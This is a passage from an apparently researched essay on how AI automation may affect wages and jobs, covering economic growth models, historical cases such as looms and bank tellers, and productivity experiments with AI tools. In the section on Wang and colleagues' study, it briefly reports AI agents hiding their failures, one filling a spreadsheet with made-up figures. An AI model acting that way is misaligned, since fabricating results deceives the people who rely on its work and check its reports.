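With ten machines per worker, this threshold is 10/11, or 91%. Wages peak before that point. In one of Korinek and Suh's illustrations, with ten times as much capital as labour and tasks that depend strongly on one another, wages rise until machines do about 83% of the tasks. They then fall by about 85% by the time automation reaches the threshold, returning to the level they would have had with no automation. Total output rises throughout.

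More machines push the threshold further away, so Korinek and Suh describe a race between automation and investment. If automation removes a constant percentage of the remaining human tasks each year, wages keep growing in the long run as long as that percentage is below the growth rate that investment can sustain, which is 18% a year with their parameters. But if human tasks have a maximum complexity, machines can perform all of them after a finite time, and no rate of saving can prevent wages from collapsing.

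They simulate four cases:

- **Business as usual:** machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks a year, output grows by about 2%, and wages rise indefinitely.
- **Full automation in 20 years:** wages grow slightly at first and collapse before automation is complete.
- **Full automation in five years:** the collapse comes after about three years.
- **A burst of automation that leaves a long tail of hard tasks:** wages collapse, then start to recover around the ninth year, once investment has made labour scarce again.

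The last case only partly supports each side of the dispute. Optimists would be right about the eventual recovery, but people would first have very low pay for most of a decade.

In *We Won't be Missed*, Pascual Restrepo (2025) assumes that computers can do all work, given enough computing power, and considers what people would still do. He calls work a bottleneck if output can grow without limit only when the amount or value of that work also grows. He suggests that energy, food, logistics and science are likely examples. He calls other work supplementary ("accessory" in his first draft), meaning that the economy can keep growing while the amount of that work stays fixed. This might be true of hospitality, literature or customer support.

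Restrepo proves that all bottleneck work, meaning the most essential tasks, is eventually automated, and that only supplementary work can stay exclusively human. If people alone did a bottleneck task, a fixed number of workers would limit what an ever larger stock of computers could achieve, so it would be worth using some of the computing power for that task.

People can still earn wages by doing work that would otherwise use computing power. A worker's pay cannot exceed the cost of the computing needed to replicate the work. The same limit applies to supplementary work, because firms would automate it if wages rose above that cost. As computing power grows, output grows with it while wages stay within the limit, so labour's share of income approaches zero.

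### Where the models disagree

Hanson's growth rate after the transition is 45% a year, while Jones and Tonetti expect 2.5% in 2075 if AI follows historical patterns. Part of the gap comes from how tasks combine. In Hanson's model, progress in some jobs can make up for stagnation in others without limit. Jones and Tonetti instead assume weak links, meaning that the tasks that improve slowly hold back total output. But Korinek and Suh also assume weak links and still get growth of 18% a year after full automation. The more important assumption is whether machines ever take over the last human tasks, because then no weak link would remain to slow growth.

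The results on wages also seem to conflict, but both can hold. Korinek and Suh describe a collapse in wages, whereas Restrepo proves that workers as a group end up earning at least as much as in an economy with no computing power. In Korinek and Suh's basic model, wages after the collapse equal those of an economy without automation. Wages can therefore rise for generations and then lose the whole gain without contradicting either result, so neither guarantees that workers keep what they earn midway through the transition.

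Hanson's workers can do worse than either, with wages below what a person needs to live on. This is because he assumes diminishing returns, under which doubling every input less than doubles output, as happens when a resource such as land is scarce. In his proof, Restrepo imagines workers who withdraw into a zone without AI and carry on as before. He acknowledges that the argument fails if they have to compete with the AI economy for a finite resource, though he thinks AI would also help expand the supply of land and energy. When Korinek and Suh add a fixed resource such as minerals to their business-as-usual case, wages peak after about ten years and labour stops being scarce after 25, even though machines can never do some tasks.

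Restrepo's model also shows why workers may fare very differently during the transition to the same long-run outcome. If computing power is scarce, automation is gradual and total wages rise meanwhile. If know-how is scarce and computing power is plentiful, firms automate each task as soon as someone works out how. People who do the last remaining tasks in a field then earn a large premium, which disappears abruptly when a system can do those tasks.

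### How long the mixed period might last

Some writers on AI use "cyborg period" or "cyborg era" for the time when people working with AI do better than either alone. It begins in a field when such teams overtake unaided people and ends when AI alone does as well as the teams. Fields can pass through it at different times, and some may skip it. In principle, a team never has to do worse than its AI, because the person can accept whatever the AI proposes, as a chess player can by playing every move the AI suggests. A more practical test of whether the period has ended is whether spending the person's pay on computing instead would produce a better result.

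In the 2026 debate over this era, some optimists expect it to last ten to twenty years because robots lag behind software and useful products have to fit local needs and laws. An essay by Oks makes another optimistic argument from comparative advantage, the principle in trade theory that a weaker producer still gains by specialising in what it is least bad at. A reply to that essay, *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss*, accepts that people with AI often outperform AI alone today, but objects that comparative advantage does not determine wages or the number of jobs.

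Suppose an hour of computing produces 100 reports or 100 designs, and an hour of human work produces one report or ten designs. The person has a comparative advantage in designs. If the hour of computing costs $500, ten designs are worth up to $50, and the person can earn a reasonable wage. If it costs $1, ten designs are worth up to ten cents, so the person can't earn a living from them despite having the same comparative advantage. *On Comparative Advantage and AGI* makes a similar point about horses, which people still keep, largely for entertainment, but in far smaller numbers than before the car.

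Brian Tomasik's essay *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* gives a reason to expect people to work alongside specialised computers for a long time. Writing mostly in 2014, Tomasik argued that almost all progress in AI had come in tiny steps, and that general ability could emerge from joining many narrow programs. If so, society would adopt a long series of partial tools before any system could do everything. He put the chance of human-level AI within about 300 years at roughly 75%, barring major disasters. He also expected that people would eventually be unable to keep up, and saw an early example in automated share trading, where software had outpaced human traders, although they were still needed for more complex tasks.

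Gradual progress can still be fast. In Korinek and Suh's five-year case, automation advances smoothly too, and wages collapse after three years. AI has also progressed much faster since 2014 than a 300-year horizon would suggest.

Human labour could stay valuable for some time after AI learns to do everything, because there may not be enough computing capacity to replace everyone. Restrepo cites estimates that the world's computers could together perform about 10²¹ operations a second in 2023 and that one human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸. Capacity would have to double at least 16 times, and perhaps 23, to match eight billion brains. This comparison probably overstates how long human labour would stay valuable, since a machine does not need to copy a whole brain to process an invoice.

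### Whether general-purpose models leave people somewhere to go

The historical case for optimism relies on people moving to other tasks. A loom could not keep accounts, so a displaced weaver could in principle learn bookkeeping. A general-purpose model may become able to do the new task at least as quickly as the displaced worker does.

Korinek and Suh's analysis of tasks supports this objection. They break work down into very small mental operations, such as recalling a fact, reading a facial expression or judging whether a draft is good enough. Seen this way, new occupations mostly recombine old operations. Writing instructions for AI models was a new job, but it consisted of setting a goal, drafting text, reading the answer and deciding whether to try again. A machine that can do each of these can do the new job as soon as the job appears. On this view, the new tasks that Acemoglu and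 Restrepo count in labour's favour protect workers only if they include an operation that machines still do badly.

An AI system that can attempt every task still leaves people with work if it is far worse at some tasks than at others, and it gives them more time to move into that work. In Hanson's model, the speed of displacement depends on how evenly computers' abilities are spread. Computers take four years to go from a quarter of the jobs to three quarters if the human advantage varies by a factor of three across that range, and about ten years at the same rates of progress if it varies by a factor of a hundred.

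Physical work is currently the clearest example of this unevenness. Korinek and Suh note that walking over rough ground feels effortless to people but takes a great deal of computation. Restrepo's conclusions hold only if computers can control machines that do such work when needed. Until they can do so cheaply, people who lose office work to a language model have other tasks to move to, but these may pay less and require skills they don't have. Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, stress how hard it is to predict which occupations will thrive, and expect AI to change the value of people's expertise as well as the number of jobs.

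General-purpose models also change the cost of automating the next task. In Imas's example, the firm had to spend $10 million to automate one task, which protected jobs that combined twenty. If the firm has already bought and connected a model for the first task, adding the second may require little more than new instructions and some checking. Having varied tasks then protects a worker less than it did against single-purpose machines, even if the tasks complement one another as strongly as before.

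## The historical record: looms, cash machines and patents

Optimists rely heavily on the examples of cotton weaving in the nineteenth century and bank tellers after the cash machine arrived. In both, employment held up for decades while machines took over much of the job, but later fell steeply, so pessimists can use the same examples.

### Weaving

*Toil and Technology* (Bessen, 2015) reports that power looms automated 98% of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth during the nineteenth century. Factory weaving jobs still grew, because cheaper cloth sold in far larger quantities. Slate (2013) reports fourfold growth in textile jobs.

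If a yard of cloth takes 2% of the labour it once did, people must use 50 times as much cloth to keep total hours level, and 200 times as much to quadruple them. Bessen later gave more modest figures for American cotton textiles. Output per hour rose nearly thirtyfold over the century and cloth consumption a hundredfold, which implies a little more than three times as many hours of work. Bessen (2008), in *More Machines or Better Machines?*, estimates that an American weaver in 1902 made over 25 times as much cloth an hour as one in 1802, a saving of about 96%. These estimates of the saving differ, but a hundredfold rise in consumption more than offsets any of them. Counting only factory jobs overstates the growth in work, because it leaves out people who had woven by hand and lost that work.

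Factories still needed weavers because power looms could not run unattended. The first power looms automatically raised and lowered the lengthwise threads, sent the shuttle across and pressed each new thread into place. A weaver still had to replace empty bobbins, mend broken threads and free stuck shuttles, and the loom stood idle in the meantime. A loom capable of four yards an hour made three if it ran 75% of the time. A beginner might keep it running only 20% of the time and make less than one yard an hour.

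Each weaver also came to tend more machines, from one handloom in 1802 to seven or eight power looms in 1902. Bessen finds that the major inventions favoured labour saving only modestly when mills first installed them, and that much of the remaining labour saving came from what weavers learned on the job. The tasks left to people were bottlenecks, so a weaver who did them faster got more cloth out of every loom. Bessen later published a revised version of this work as *More Machines, Better Machines…or Better Workers?* (2012).

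Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) point out in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* that real wages for British cotton weavers did not rise for decades, even as cotton textiles became one of the country's largest industries. Bessen says factory wages stagnated in a similar way and rose only when skills and training became standardised. Weavers' pay then rose sharply relative to other workers' pay in the late nineteenth century. Handloom weavers fared worst. Machine spinning at first raised demand for their work by making yarn cheap, but the power loom then took over the weaving.

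American mills weaving broad cloth from cotton and synthetic fibres still employed over 300,000 production workers in 1958, but only 16,000 by 2011. Bessen attributes some of this loss to foreign trade, especially since the mid-1990s, but thinks technology and changing demand explain most of the wider decline in manufacturing jobs since the 1950s.

By 2011, output per hour in cotton textiles was more than 800 times its 1810 level. It rose nearly thirtyfold in the nineteenth century, so it must have risen by a similar factor afterwards. Yet textile jobs, which had grown in the nineteenth century, declined in the later period. In Bessen's demand model, this happened because cloth was by then so cheap that people already had most of what they wanted.

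### Bank tellers

Cash machines took over some of bank tellers' most common tasks, such as paying out money and accepting deposits. Between 1985 and 2002, the number of cash machines in the United States grew from 60,000 to 352,000, while the number of tellers rose from 500,000 to 527,000 (econlife, 2015). Total American employment grew by about a quarter over the same period, so tellers became a smaller share of the workforce. Schickling (2026), in *Vanguard Chief Economist*, describes teller employment as broadly stable from 1980 to 2010.

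Bessen gives two reasons why teller jobs survived. Cash machines made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them to compete for customers. Tellers' remaining tasks also became more valuable, as they got to know customers, especially small businesses, and sold them other financial products.

In the average urban market, the number of tellers needed to run a branch fell from 20 to 13 between 1988 and 2004, while the number of urban branches rose by 43%. Together, these changes imply a 7% fall in teller jobs, since 100 branches with 20 tellers each (2,000 tellers) became 143 branches with 13 each (1,859 tellers). The number of branches would have had to grow by 54% to keep all the jobs. National teller employment rose over roughly the same period, so other factors must have contributed, such as growth outside these urban markets.

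#### How much banking law contributed

Cash machines may not explain all of those branches. In *The ATM automation meme*, Chace draws on an analysis by the finance writer Erik Sherman to argue that most of the growth in branches came from the Riegle-Neal Act of 1994, which removed many restrictions on opening branches across state lines. Chace's evidence is that most of the growth came after the act and that teller numbers did not rise in the same way in other countries.

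The timing is weak evidence, because American banks also began installing cash machines much faster in the mid-1990s. The comparison with other countries is stronger evidence, because they had cash machines without the American law. Both explanations can be true, since the law let banks expand and cheaper branches made expansion more profitable. But the whole 43% cannot be treated as a response to lower costs, and Bessen's article does not separate the two causes.

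The case also fits the theory of cheaper output only loosely. Customers mostly benefited from the lower costs by getting a nearer branch rather than a lower price. Banks wanted those branches partly to win customers from one another, and that demand can disappear once every neighbourhood has enough branches. In a forecast for 2010 to 2020, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics expected branch growth to slow partly because some areas already had "an abundance of banks".

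#### The fall after 2010

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 608,000 bank tellers in May 2007 (*Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2007*) and 339,200 in 2025, a fall of 44%. It expects a further 13% decline by 2035.

| Year | Tellers in the US | Change since 1985 |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 500,000 | |
| 2002 | 527,000 | +5% |
| 2007 | 608,000 | +22% |
| 2010 | 560,000 | +12% |
| 2020 | 432,500 | −14% |
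| 2025 | 339,200 | −32% |
| 2035 (projected) | 294,500 | −41% |

The 1985 figure is a round number, and the official figures come from more than one series, so small differences between years mean little. For 2020, the agency's employment projections start from 432,500 tellers, while its survey of employers gives 423,570.

In *Why ATMs didn't kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did* (2026), the writer David Oks argues that replacing labour takes much more than automating tasks. Cash machines did some of a branch's work, but people still needed the branch until mobile banking let them do without it. Schickling makes the same distinction and reports that the share of customers who banked mainly at branches fell from 36% in 2007 to 9% in 2025. He adds that the change also needed a law, passed in 2000, that gave electronic signatures the same legal force as ink.

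The dates fit this argument, but branch closures caused only some of the job losses. There were still 18% more bank branches in 2017 than in 2000, according to Brookings' *Not all robots take your job, some become your co-worker* (2019). By then, official data in the St. Louis Fed's FRED database show, the number of full-time tellers had already fallen from 274,000 to 209,000. That series fluctuates from year to year and leaves out part-time tellers, but the number of tellers per branch had clearly fallen. Banks could cut staff as fewer customers came in, well before it made sense to close a branch.

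In a *Financial Times* column summarised in Feedbagel's *AI automation anxiety*, the Oxford economist Carl Benedikt Frey says it is premature to take reassurance from the history of bank tellers and predicts that AI will create a "self-service economy" by shifting work to consumers. AI Directory, which also summarises the column, reports that Frey would replace the usual question of whether a machine can do a job with the question of whether the customer can do without it.

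A customer who photographs a cheque with a phone does part of the teller's old job without pay. Paid hours per deposit fall by more than total human hours, and usage can grow without new hiring. The remaining human tasks protect jobs only if customers cannot easily do those tasks themselves. This is a gap in the optimistic argument, although examples from banking and shops cannot show how much professional work AI will move to customers. Some people will still prefer to pay someone else, to save time or to have someone to hold responsible for mistakes.

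### Telephone operators and human computers

Early telephone exchanges needed an operator to connect each call by hand. Automatic switching replaced this central task by letting callers dial numbers themselves. As telephone use grew, exchanges then needed more switching equipment but hardly any more operators for local calls.

Telephone operation was once one of the most common jobs for young American women. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T mechanised more than half of the American telephone network, city by city. In *Answering the Call of Automation*, James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross (2024) used these staggered dates to compare young women's employment in cities that had mechanised and cities that had not yet done so. After a city mechanised, the number of young women who worked as operators fell by 50% to 80%.

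Overall employment among later generations of young women did not fall, because clerical and service jobs grew enough to replace the missing operator jobs. To find out what happened to the existing operators, the two economists linked individual women's records from one census to the next. A decade later, these women were more likely than comparable women to be in lower-paid occupations or out of work. The local economy adjusted, largely because new entrants chose other jobs, but many former operators did not recover. Both sides of the debate can therefore cite the study, depending on whether they care about the number of jobs or the workers who lose them.

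Even in this case, operators did not disappear at once, because they still handled long-distance calls and other requests. Automation rarely eliminates an occupation completely. According to Bessen's *Why automation doesn't mean a robot is going to take your job*, only elevator operators, of the 270 detailed occupations in the 1950 census, appear to have disappeared because of automation. Others disappeared for different reasons, such as telegraph operators when the telegraph became obsolete and boardinghouse keepers when people stopped wanting the service. The count does not show how many people kept their work, because an occupation that loses 95% of its workers still counts as surviving.

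Arithmetic is the most extreme example. "Computer" was once a job title for people who calculated by hand. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), the economist William Nordhaus traced the performance and cost of calculation from those workers to modern machines. He found that performance had improved by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion since manual calculation, depending on the standard used, and that progress sped up sharply around the Second World War.

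Usage grew on a similarly vast scale. Restrepo cites an estimate of 10²¹ operations a second for the world's computers in 2023, more than 100 billion times what eight billion people could do at one operation a second each. Demand for calculation has therefore shown no sign of running out, even after a price fall with few parallels in history. But the human work in each calculation fell practically to zero, so this growth brought back none of the old calculating jobs. It did create work for programmers, engineers and many others who use the results. The optimistic case depends on this kind of gain when a machine takes over a task completely.

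### Evidence from many occupations

Anyone can find an occupation that supports their view, so studies that cover many occupations are more informative. These studies have to measure how exposed each occupation is to technology, and their results depend on how they measure it.

#### Computer use at work

Bessen used a US government survey that asked workers whether they used a computer in their jobs. For each occupation within each industry, he compared how widely workers used computers with the growth of employment. He assumed that occupations with more computer use had automated more of their tasks.

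Employment grew faster in occupations that used computers, by an extra 1.7% a year at the average level of use. But an occupation tended to grow more slowly when other occupations in its industry used computers. Graphic designers with computers, for example, took over work from typesetters. After subtracting these losses, the net gain was only 0.45% a year. Over 25 years, that compounds to about 12%, compared with about 52% before subtracting the losses.

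Bessen acknowledges that the relationship may not be causal, since something else may have made computer-using occupations grow. Computer use is also only a rough measure of automation. A manager who writes emails and a clerk whose software does most of the bookkeeping both count as computer users, although the technology affects their jobs very differently. The finding is better evidence against massive job losses than for job creation.

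Low-wage occupations tended to lose jobs, while high-wage ones tended to gain them. In related work on whole industries, Bessen found that computer use between 1984 and 2007 was associated with significant job losses in manufacturing and a weak increase in employment elsewhere. He had predicted this difference because he thought demand for manufactured goods was closer to its limit.

#### New job titles

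Technology also creates new kinds of work, so growth in existing occupations is only part of the record. *New Frontiers* (2024), by David Autor, Caroline Chin, Anna Salomons and Bryan Seegmiller, dates the appearance of new job titles from 1940 to 2018. It does this by comparing successive editions of the index of job titles that the US Census Bureau uses to classify people's answers about their work. The paper estimates that more than six in ten American workers now have specialties that did not exist in 1940.

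They also matched the text of patents to occupations. They counted a patent as a sign of automation if it resembled the tasks that workers in an occupation performed, and as a sign of augmentation if it resembled what the occupation produced. New job titles appeared more often in occupations with more augmentation and less often in those with more automation. Augmentation also raised demand for an occupation's workers, while automation lowered it.

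The six-in-ten figure does not count the jobs that machines removed, so it does not show on its own that new work makes up for lost work. Some new titles may also describe old work more narrowly. After about 1980, automation reduced demand for labour more strongly than before, while augmentation did not raise it any more strongly. Much of the new work before 1980 was in middle-paid factory and office jobs, but since then it has been mainly in highly paid professions and, to a lesser extent, in low-paid services.

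#### Patents since 1850

The longest record comes from Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Technology and Labor Markets*. They had a language model with web search describe the tasks in each census occupation for every decade from 1850 to 2010. They then converted these descriptions and patent texts into numbers and measured how similar they were. A task counts as exposed when its description closely resembles the patents of the time.

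Their main innovation is to measure how exposure is spread across an occupation's tasks, as well as its average. Suppose two jobs have ten tasks each. New technology somewhat improves machines for all ten tasks in the first job, while in the second it greatly improves machines for two tasks and leaves the other eight alone. The average exposure might be the same, but the model predicts that the second job will do better, because only its workers can move their time to tasks that the technology does not affect.

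The data support the prediction. NBER's *Technological Advance and Labor Demand* (2026), a summary of the study, reports three effects on employment growth over the following decade:

| Change in exposure | Change in ten-year employment growth |
|---|---|
| Average exposure one standard deviation higher | 11 to 13 percentage points lower |
| Exposure more concentrated by one standard deviation, same average | 6 to 7 points higher |
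| More patents relevant to the whole industry | 8 to 11 points higher |

Concentrated exposure offsets roughly half of the damage that higher average exposure does. An occupation can still grow if its whole industry benefits enough from new technology, as weaving did when cheap cloth attracted new buyers.

Patents could respond to the job market rather than change it, for example if inventors target occupations whose workers are scarce. To address this, Liu and colleagues used breakthroughs in one field that later led to inventions in another. Advances in information storage, for instance, led to better computing machines in the 1980s and 1990s. The market for clerks is unlikely to have caused the storage breakthroughs, so the later effect on clerks is more plausibly due to the technology.

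The results are broadly consistent across periods, except for 1880 to 1920, when changes in how the census defined occupations make comparisons unreliable. Many inventions have no patent, and the study cannot measure when firms adopted the ones that do. A language model's account of what a clerk did in 1850 may also be wrong. Most importantly, because the study compares occupations with one another, it can show that exposed occupations shrank relative to others, but not whether technology raised or lowered the total demand for human work.

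It also found that the kind of work technology replaces has changed. Exposure of manual tasks to new technology predicted job losses throughout the period. Exposure of mental tasks was associated with job gains before about 1960 and with losses afterwards, when computers began to do such work. The share of patents related to mental tasks rose from about 8% in 1850 to 36% in 2010. Exposure of interpersonal tasks had no consistent effect on employment.

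Older workers suffered more than younger ones when technology affected their occupation, probably because more of their skills were specific to the old methods. When exposure to the technology was concentrated in a few tasks, the youngest workers gained the most. As with the telephone operators, an occupation's total employment can hide large differences in how its workers fare.

From 1910 to 2020, technology favoured occupations with more education, higher pay and more women. Liu and colleagues expect AI to partly reverse this, assuming that it mainly replaces mental tasks that require less than five years of training. They forecast that demand for middle-skill occupations will grow between 0.29 and 0.85 percentage points a year faster than demand for various kinds of white-collar work. The historical estimates support their method, but the result depends on that assumption, and the five-year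 limit could prove too low.

### How the choice of cases and dates affects the answer

Writers chose looms and cash machines as examples in hindsight, because employment surprisingly grew after automation. They could just as easily have chosen telephone and elevator operators to show that automation eliminates jobs. Studies of many occupations reduce this selection problem, but they estimate average effects, and a new technology may resemble the exceptions.

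The dates chosen matter as much as the cases. A history of cotton weaving that ends in 1900 shows a machine creating jobs, but by 2011 the trade had nearly disappeared in the United States. Bank teller employment was 22% above its 1985 level in 2007 and 32% below it in 2025. Bessen's 2015 article on tellers charted the years in which the jobs had survived, and his account of those years can be correct even though employment later fell.

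The totals also don't show what would have happened without the machine. If banks would have opened as many branches without cash machines, they would have needed far more tellers, so the machine destroyed jobs even though the total was stable. If high costs would have kept banks from opening those branches, the machine may have saved jobs. Studies such as the one by Feigenbaum and Gross come closer to an answer because they can use cities that had not yet switched to estimate what might have happened otherwise.

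Schickling thinks AI is still in a phase like that of the cash machine, in which it automates some tasks and leaves most jobs intact. That may be right, but the record offers no reliable way to tell when such a phase will end. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics did not foresee the end of that phase for bank tellers. It projected that the number of tellers would rise slightly between 2010 and 2020, to 567,300, although it already mentioned online and mobile banking as a threat. The actual number in 2020 was about a quarter lower than projected. The bureau then projected 359,400 tellers for 2030, and employment had already fallen below that level by 2025.

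## Controlled experiments: people, machines and both together

Historical records rarely show what would have happened without the machine. A controlled experiment can show this for a single task, because researchers randomly assign who gets the tool. They can measure augmentation by comparing people who have the tool with people who don't, and can test whether the person still adds anything by comparing people who have the tool with the tool alone.

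Suppose a doctor diagnoses 60% of cases correctly, an AI system 80%, and the doctor using the system 72%. The system raises the doctor's score by 12 points, so its maker can fairly call it a successful aid, but the hospital would gain another 8 points by using the system alone.

Kulveit and colleagues propose testing four arrangements on the same set of real software problems: people alone, AI alone, people working with AI in real time, and people who hand work to AI and return to it later. Most trials have compared only people working with AI and people working without it.

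### Writing and coding with the first models

Early trials found large time savings on short, well-defined tasks. Noy and Zhang (2023), in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, gave 453 college-educated professionals writing tasks typical of their occupations, such as press releases and short reports. Half of them could use ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, for their second task. Those with ChatGPT took 40% less time than the others, and evaluators rated their work 18% higher. The weaker writers gained most, a pattern also found in a large study of call-centre staff.

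Programmers saved even more time in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), a trial of GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as the programmer types. The 95 participants had to write a simple web server in JavaScript as fast as they could, and those with Copilot took about 56% less time. But the task was a textbook exercise, and the training data for Copilot's model probably included many similar programs.

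*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2024) combined three field trials of real work by 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. Each company gave Copilot to a random group of its developers. Those who used it completed 26% more pull requests (packages of changes submitted for review), with a wide margin of error. This measure is open to doubt because a developer can split the same work into more pull requests.

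### Experienced developers on their own projects

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial designed to avoid both problems. The researchers, from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, recruited 16 developers who had worked for an average of five years on large, mature open-source projects, and paid them $150 an hour. The developers first listed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each. A virtual coin flip then determined whether they could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

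Developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they were allowed to use AI. They had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of 39% and 38%, respectively.

To find the cause, Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and labelled 143 hours of screen recordings. They found evidence that five contributed: the developers were too optimistic about AI, they already knew their code very well, the projects were large and complex, the AI's suggestions were often unreliable, and the AI lacked the unwritten knowledge that regular contributors share. Most of these are specific to the setting. A newcomer to the same code would have known less about it and might have gained from the same tool.

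The result also came from one generation of models. In August 2025 METR started a larger trial with newer tools, including agents (AI systems that carry out many steps on their own). It covered 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain why they no longer trust the design. Many developers declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour. Of those who took part, between 30% and 50% said they held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI.

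Holding back those tasks can hide the whole effect. Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI halves the time for five of them but not the rest. AI then saves a quarter of the developer's hours. If the developer submits only the five tasks that AI doesn't speed up, the trial will show no saving.

Some developers worked on something else while an AI agent ran, so their recorded hours were a less reliable measure of how long the tasks took. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to the group without AI.

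METR (2026) estimates that AI cut the time per task by 18% for the ten returning developers (confidence interval from a 38% saving to a 9% loss) and by 4% for the new recruits (from a 15% saving to a 9% loss). Both intervals include zero, but METR thinks the true savings are probably larger. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), a reanalysis of the data, finds speedups of between 5% and 25% depending on the context, and about 20% overall with values deliberately chosen to favour a large effect. The newer tools probably saved time, but the trial leaves the amount very uncertain.

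People report much larger gains when asked directly. In METR's (2026) survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of the increase in the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. Part of the gap between speed and value exists because AI changes which tasks people choose. A researcher might use it to build a data display in an hour that would once have taken a week, but that nobody would have thought worth a week's work.

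Even the lower answers may be too high. Respondents thought AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when METR's first trial was measuring a slowdown among developers. The two groups were different people doing different work, so both results could be right, but the developers in the trial misjudged their own speed by about 40 percentage points.

METR has since tried a design that doesn't require anyone to work without AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a program that trains AI models. They were randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the others reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup, or about 45% fewer human hours for the same result. This was a small pilot on one task, and it measured the gain from a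 better model rather than the gain from having AI at all.

### Handing over a step or the whole task

How people use a tool may matter as much as which tool they have. For *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025), Wang, Shao and colleagues hired three freelancers for each of 16 computer tasks, such as analysing data and designing a logo. The freelancers could use any software, and about a quarter used AI. Those who used it for a particular step, such as finding ideas for a logo, worked 24.3% faster than people without AI, while those who handed it the entire task were 17.7% slower.

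Wang and colleagues give two reasons for the slowdown. People who handed the task to the AI switched from building the product to reviewing and debugging the AI's version, which often took longer than doing the task by hand. They also tended to have less expertise in the task, so they were probably slower at finding and fixing mistakes.

The freelancers chose for themselves how to use AI, so it is hard to tell how much of the slowdown came from the method. The slower ones may have been less skilled workers who would have been slow in any case. Only about a dozen of the 48 recorded work sessions involved AI, and in three quarters of those the freelancers used it for single steps, so the evidence for the slowdown comes from roughly three sessions.

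Kulveit and colleagues describe a study by Chen and Chan on creative work, in which non-experts came closer to expert quality when a language model commented on their drafts. When the model wrote the draft instead, experts did worse because they stuck too closely to it.

Wang and colleagues also ran AI agents alone on the same tasks. On tasks that both the agents and the freelancers completed successfully, the agents took 88.3% less time. One agent system cost between $0.94 and $2.39 a task, depending on the model, while the freelancers charged $24.79 on average. But the agents succeeded far less often, and they sometimes hid their failures. One that could not read scanned bills filled a spreadsheet with plausible made-up figures.

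At these prices, the cost of computing hardly matters. Even with the more expensive model, an employer would still save money if checking and repairing the agent's work took up to 90% of the time the whole task used to take. Whether to use the agent therefore depends mostly on how long the checking takes, and it took too long for the few freelancers who handed over whole tasks.

Dividing the task between a person and an agent worked better. In one demonstration, an agent failed at a data analysis because it could not navigate the folders. When a person collected the files first, the agent finished the analysis correctly, and the work took 68.7% less time than a person needed alone. The person's part was small but essential, and a slightly better agent would not need it.

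### When a team beats the better of the two

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the broadest evidence on whether people add anything. It covers 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

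When people outperformed the AI, adding the AI usually helped. In an experiment on identifying birds in photographs, people got 81% right, the AI 73% and the combination 90%. Adding a person usually made the result worse when the AI was stronger. In a test of spotting fake hotel reviews, people got 55% right, the AI 73% and the combination 69%.

The loss occurs when the person introduces more errors than they correct. Suppose an AI is right in 90 of 100 cases, and a person who sees its answers overrules it in 20. If 5 of those changes correct a mistake and 15 replace a right answer with a wrong one, the team gets 80 cases right. If the AI improves to 98 right answers, the person can correct at most two errors, so three mistaken changes are enough to make the team worse than the AI alone. A person whose judgement stays the same can therefore go from useful to harmful as the AI improves.

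A more accurate AI does not always improve a team's results. Kulveit and colleagues cite experiments by Bansal and others in which teams did worse with the most accurate system, because people found it hard to predict when it would be wrong.

In the meta-analysis, teams of people and machines tended to do worse on decisions, such as classifying an image, than the better of the two alone. They did significantly better on creative tasks, such as writing text, than on decisions. However, only about a tenth of the results came from creative tasks, and the average gain on these over the better of the two was too uncertain to rule out zero.

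Almost none of the experiments divided the work in advance by what people and AI each did best. Typically the AI gave advice and the person made the final decision. This arrangement is common in practice, but it is a poor test of the economic argument, which is about people and machines doing different tasks. Kulveit and colleagues mention a more encouraging case, in which people and AI appraising medical research together were 89% to 96% accurate, better than either alone.

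Most of the 106 experiments also used AI far weaker than today's. In November 2026, Hong tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). None met the group's standard for an employee, so people evidently still contribute something to that work. But the test does not show how much human time it would take to bring the models' output up to that standard.

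### Medical diagnosis

Medicine has some of the best three-way comparisons, because researchers can give the same written cases to doctors and to a model. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh and colleagues, 2024) randomly assigned 50 doctors to work through cases with or without OpenAI's GPT-4. Both groups could use their normal reference sources. The doctors with GPT-4 scored barely higher, and the difference was not statistically significant. GPT-4 alone scored far above both groups.

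The comparison was somewhat unfair to the doctors who had the model. The researchers wrote careful instructions for the test of GPT-4 alone, while the doctors wrote their own without being trained to. Some of the gap may therefore come from inexperience with the tool, which training could fix.

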